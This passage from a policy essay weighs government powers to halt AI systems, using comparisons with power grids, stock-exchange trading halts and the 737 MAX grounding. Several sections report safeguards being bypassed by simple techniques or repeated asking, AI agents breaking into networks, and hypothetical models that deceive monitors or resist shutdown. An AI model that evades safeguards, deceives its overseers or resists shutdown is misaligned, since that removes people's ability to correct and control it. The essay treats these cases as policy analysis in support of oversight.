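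The objection is weak when the government stops AI agents from breaking into computers, because that targets conduct. It is stronger when the government stops a model from answering questions on a subject, and strongest if the subject is political. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this puts protected expression at risk.

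If courts treat a halt as a restraint on speech, the House bill's appeal rules could be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. The bill instead leaves it to the halted company to go to court.

### The fear that emergencies become normal

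Many critics of emergency powers worry more about officials using them out of habit than about one vindictive official abusing them. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI could get officials into the habit of invoking emergency powers before any emergency has happened. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin think officials already do this with other emergency powers. In a chapter for a Cato handbook, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), they describe many of those powers as "near-blank checks".

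Declaring a national emergency already gives a US president access to more than 130 emergency powers, according to a count cited in the Cato Institute's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*. The paper also describes a provision of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets the president seize or close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Some people have called that provision an internet kill switch.

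Rozenshtein expects AI to make the problem worse. In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, he predicts that AI crises will justify broad presidential action and that courts will defer to it, as they have in emergencies since the Civil War. The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend Anthropic's designation gives this some support. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. But the same court does not always defer. In September it unanimously rejected the Energy Department's broad reading of "emergency."

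### The reply that improvised powers are worse

Supporters of a statute answer that the government is already stopping AI systems, with fewer limits than a statute would impose. The June directive came with no published standard, no timetable for an appeal and no duty to report to Congress. Maldonado adds that officials presented their evidence orally.

The directive also went against the administration's own policy. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive imposed the mandatory licensing the order had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary system. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which supports AI oversight, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.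 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* expects the government to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions" if no legislation is passed.

A commentator in War on the Rocks argues that, whatever anyone's motives, the government had no trusted process for testing the claim of danger and, even if the claim was right, ended up taking one technology company's word over another's.

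This reply is persuasive only if the new power replaces the old ones. The House bill does not make the new power the only legal way to stop an AI system, so a Secretary who could not show that a covered incident had occurred could still ask Commerce to send another export letter. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1978 by declaring its new surveillance law and the existing wiretap law the exclusive means of conducting certain kinds of surveillance. A similar provision in the AI bill would make the supporters' argument much stronger.

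### Automatic expiry

*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) calls on Congress to start restricting emergency powers. Somin's proposals include short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

Automatic expiry fills the largest gap in the House bill. It also means an official must act to continue a halt, whereas under the bill the company must act to end it. The Campbell renewals show that someone other than the Secretary should approve extensions.

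Congress is poorly suited to approving a halt during the first few weeks. It may be in recess, and most members cannot judge whether a developer has repaired a filter. If an order lapsed because Congress was busy, a dangerous system could return to service without anyone deciding that it should. Congress is better suited to approving a halt that lasts for months, because that is closer to a policy than an emergency measure.

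### Rapid review by a judge

Anthropic's two lawsuits give some idea of how fast courts can work. The California court blocked the measures 17 days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse an emergency request for a suspension, and 200 days from the first filing to reach its judgment. For a model with a useful life of 12 months, 28 days would be about 8 per cent of that life and 200 days more than half.

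The D.C. Circuit is also not well suited to settling technical facts, because an appeals court works from a written record and does not question witnesses. A trial judge could hear from both sides' engineers and appoint an independent expert. That might have helped in the Pentagon case, where the government's claim about access to deployed models did not hold up under scrutiny but was still disputed for months.

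Surveillance law offers a faster procedure. In an emergency, the US Attorney General may authorise surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a special court for one within seven days. Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside advisers, some with technical expertise. Critics complain that the court usually hears only from the government and approves nearly every application. This criticism would be weaker in an AI case, because the developer would already know about the order and could argue against it.

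A judge working this quickly will make mistakes, and wrongly releasing a dangerous system could be worse than halting a safe one for another week. Letting the judge narrow an order as well as cancel it would reduce that risk. For example, a judge who doubted the evidence about a model's agents could let ordinary chat resume while keeping the agents off.

### An independent operator and publication

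Mike Litvinenko, the head of a technology company, said in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that shutdown authority should belong to a public body with technical capacity, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Of the remedies, this body is the most like a grid operator and probably the hardest to create. Most people with the right expertise work for AI developers or hope to, so commercial interests could still influence it through hiring.

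Political independence is also hard to secure. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The president could probably fire a director of AI emergencies just as freely. Congress could instead leave the decision with the Secretary but require a written finding from technical staff first. A Secretary could still pressure those staff, but a false finding could be traced to the person who signed it.

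Publication is the least burdensome remedy and makes the others work better. Michigan could challenge the evidence behind the Campbell orders because the Energy Department publishes them. An AI order would sometimes need to leave out details, since a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. The Secretary could immediately publish the order and a plain statement of the danger, give the technical evidence to the judge and the developer, and release the rest after the developer had fixed the flaw.

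## Where the comparison between grids and AI breaks down

A grid operator can save a whole region from a blackout by cutting power to almost any customers in the right place, because of how electricity behaves. AI systems behave differently, and an order against one model may leave the danger running on another company's machines, or on machines that nobody has listed. The comparison holds best when the danger comes from the total activity of many AI agents acting at once. For some other dangers, stock exchanges and aviation regulators are better models.

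### Cutting the right system

A grid operator can relieve a power shortage by cutting off a steelworks that did not cause it. An AI emergency usually comes from one system or one group of users, so halting other models does not help. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a pause at Anthropic and Google would not have slowed them. An official has to find the source before giving a useful order, and may identify the wrong one.

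Sometimes several developers have the same problem. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. That is a good argument for orders that cover several companies at once, but it doesn't make the companies interchangeable. Reducing a 1,000-megawatt shortage by 750 megawatts solves three-quarters of the problem, whereas halting three of the four developers' models leaves the fourth developer's models as dangerous as before.

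### Measuring the danger

Different tests of the same AI model can give different results, whereas two frequency meters on the same grid give the same reading. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, but in long simulated attacks on a company network, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no defenders fighting back, so neither result shows directly what GLM-5.2 could do to a real company. An official who wanted to stop a model before it did harm would have to rely on evidence like this.

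Grid operators rely on inference too. Every few minutes, control-room computers simulate the loss of each major line and power plant. If the simulation shows that one failure would overload another line, the operator may order a plant to change its output, even though every meter reading is still normal. So an emergency power can work without a direct measurement of the danger. But operators have good reason to trust their simulations, because lines fail often and engineers can compare the predictions with what happened. Officials overseeing AI have no such record of disasters to check their forecasts against.

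### Several developers and several governments

ERCOT can instruct every large power plant on its grid, but the June directive bound only Anthropic. Transformer reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the same week, and that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 a few days later. Neither was clearly a match for Mythos. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. The directive therefore withheld something users could not simply get elsewhere, although the alternatives were improving quickly.

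*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists cross-border harm among the reasons for countries to make rules together. Europe's grid shows that countries can cooperate even in an emergency. On 8 January 2021, a fault at a Croatian substation split the continental grid in two and left the western half short of power. Operators in France and Italy cut about 1,700 megawatts of demand from industrial customers who had agreed to be disconnected, and the two halves were reconnected in about an hour. France helped because its grid ran at the same frequency as its neighbours' and it would have lost power with them. Governments have a weaker reason to help with AI, since a system attacking American hospitals might do no harm in the country where it runs.

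The United States has one large advantage because most of the chips are there. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 per cent in China. An American order could therefore reach a Chinese model running on an American cloud company's machines, if the law covered the cloud company. This would help most against dangers that need an enormous amount of computing, and less against a criminal group that needs only a few servers and can find them in the other 28 per cent.

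### Users who switch

A factory that loses its grid connection may have a generator, but it can't plug into a rival grid. AI users can often switch to a rival provider. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes trying Moonshot's new model on the day it appeared, using a tool that can send prompts to any service that accepts OpenAI's format. Switching means changing a web address, an access key and the name of the model. Kimi also cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

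Switching reduces the effect of an order on one developer:

net reduction = requests blocked × (1 − share that switch)

If an order blocks 400 requests a second and 70 per cent of them go to other providers, the total across all providers falls by only 120 a second. Criminals are probably more likely to switch than ordinary users, who may wait.

An order to slow or stop only the newest models would have missed nearly all the misuse described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of illicit distillation, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. However, these are only the notable cases that Anthropic caught, and Fable 5 was public for only part of that period.

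Other providers may not have room for everyone who wants to switch. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. If an order sent tens of millions of people to other providers on the same afternoon, many would have to wait.

Users' ability to switch models weakens an order meant to stop a particular use of AI, but it makes an order to halt a faulty model much less disruptive. Officials want the faulty model's users to move to one without the fault, and the easier that is, the less harm the halt does. Cutting off a factory's electricity is harmful largely because the factory has no alternative supply.

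### Copies beyond recall

The Campbell coal plant stands on one site in Michigan, so officials who want to close it or keep it open know where it is. A model's weights are a file that can be copied, and officials may not know who has a copy. A company with a licensed copy at least has a contract with the developer, but someone who has downloaded published weights may not have told anyone.

These downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major downloadable model's score. On 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Other estimates are longer, partly because they measure different things. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks the models can handle, while Barry's *Open-weight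 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares only hacking ability.

| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 93 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Both models that the Commerce Department restricted in June now have a downloadable counterpart. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and it performs about as well as Fable 5 by Raschka's figures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights on 4 November. A permanent American ban on Mythos 5 would therefore have kept that level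 of hacking ability out of general circulation for less than five months.

This severely limits what an order binding only large American developers can achieve. Under the House bill, the Secretary might be able to make Amazon stop serving Ergo, if Amazon earned enough from it, but people who had already downloaded Ergo could keep using it. The order also wouldn't reach Moonshot's own service in China. Such an order can stop a faulty system that an American company runs, and it can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not reverse it.

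Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted by TechRound, thinks a kill switch is the wrong design because it assumes "a central point of control that AI deployment does not have". He would prefer independent, real-time audits, with power to enforce the results. Audits would improve the evidence about systems that companies run openly, but auditors would have as much trouble finding a private copy as anyone trying to switch it off.

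A delay of a few months can still be worth a lot. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, was available by September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested other downloadable models in July. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task in AISI's tests, asking again was usually enough to make it comply.

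Copying the weights is also much cheaper than running them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, so running a copy takes something like a server with eight of the best AI chips. Few people own such a server, but a criminal group can rent one, and the group doesn't need the biggest model. Bogaart and her colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

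Governments have considered acting before a developer publishes its weights. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the export control list, as Lawfare recounts, but its rule exempted published weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, welcomed the decision. It is right that many harmless projects depend on such models, including one that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on East African farmers' phones without needing a signal.

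### When total volume is the danger

The grid comparison is strongest when many AI agents put pressure on a shared resource. Network defenders faced this kind of pressure in late 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software frameworks that let AI agents search a network exhaustively, learn from each failure and try again. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

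The agents exploited only known kinds of weakness. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed the scale on which attackers could now find and use them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of newly disclosed flaws nicknamed "Black October" and cites a report that emergency cyber teams were strained. An incident team that can handle ten break-ins a week would struggle with twenty, but could cope again if any ten stopped, whichever models the attackers used.

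Attackers like these could easily have avoided rate limits at the big developers. The NCSC attributes their lower costs largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Nobody can impose a rate limit on a model that attackers run themselves. A reseller can get around a cap by using many accounts, although lower caps would force it to open more accounts and raise its prices.

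Attackers also have a strong financial reason to use downloadable models. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek made less progress per attempt, but that matters less to someone attacking thousands of poorly defended targets.

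Limits closer to the targets would have worked better. A company can cap login attempts on its own systems whatever model is making them, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The frameworks also produce a lot of conspicuous activity, which is easy to detect for now and which cloud companies could use to find and suspend the rented servers behind an attack.

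Rate limits would be much more useful against an overload that honest users cause. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a widely used program can check 100 reports of security flaws a day, but AI agents send them 160, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. Agents used by customers of three AI developers send 80, 50 and 30 of the reports, respectively.

| Developer | Reports a day | Same percentage cut for all | First developer cut alone |
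|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 31 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 100 | 100 |

Either cut stops the backlog from growing, just as cutting any 60 megawatts of demand would relieve a 60-megawatt shortage. The developers can enforce a limit because the users are customers of their hosted services. If all three developers impose one together, few users will gain by switching. However, some of the missing reports would have described flaws that attackers might find first. The developers could reduce that risk by letting the most serious reports through, much as utilities spare hospitals.

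### Trading halts on stock exchanges

American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and close for the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the rule in advance and the exchanges apply it automatically, so no official has to decide anything while prices are falling. All American stock exchanges stop at the same moment, so traders cannot move their orders from one to another. Investors who wanted to sell get no compensation. The rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

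This is a good model for fast-moving problems among many AI agents when nobody yet knows the cause, such as thousands of purchasing agents bidding against one another and driving up prices. A short stop gives people time to look for the cause, and the losses are small enough that it can be automatic and without compensation. Because the halt is simultaneous, it also solves the switching problem, at least among the companies the rule covers.

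A 15-minute pause would do little about a model that deceives its monitors, because the model would be just as deceptive afterwards. An announced threshold can also speed up the behaviour it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading after large falls, then dropped it within a week after it had closed the market early on two days. Traders had apparently rushed to sell before the halt. Attackers who could see an AI limit approaching might also rush to act before it took effect.

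### Grounding a type of aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator grounded the type the day after the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later, after satellite data suggested that the two flights had followed similar paths. Its order covered every 737 MAX flown by an American airline or in American airspace, regardless of the airline's record, and did not affect other aircraft types. The order had no fixed end date, and the FAA lifted it after 20 months, once Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software and the agency had approved new pilot training. The government did not pay anyone for the lost flights, but Boeing set aside more than $8 billion to compensate its airline customers.

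Grounding suits a fault that every copy of a model shares, such as a tendency to resist shutdown or hide what it is doing. It makes sense to stop all the copies, because even a careful customer's copy has the fault, and to keep them stopped until somebody can explain and repair it. Customers can switch to other models in the meantime, as airlines used other aircraft. It was also sensible that the company that designed the faulty product paid the customers who couldn't use it.

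Aviation regulators did not need a single world authority to ground the 737 MAX. Those in most large markets had closed their airspace to the aircraft before the FAA acted, so it had already lost much of its use. The European Commission could put similar pressure on an AI developer by withdrawing a model from the European market before the United States acted.

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX completely because every aircraft has a registration number and needs an airport. Listing every copy of an AI model is feasible if only its developer and a few cloud companies run it, but it is already too late to do this for Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo.
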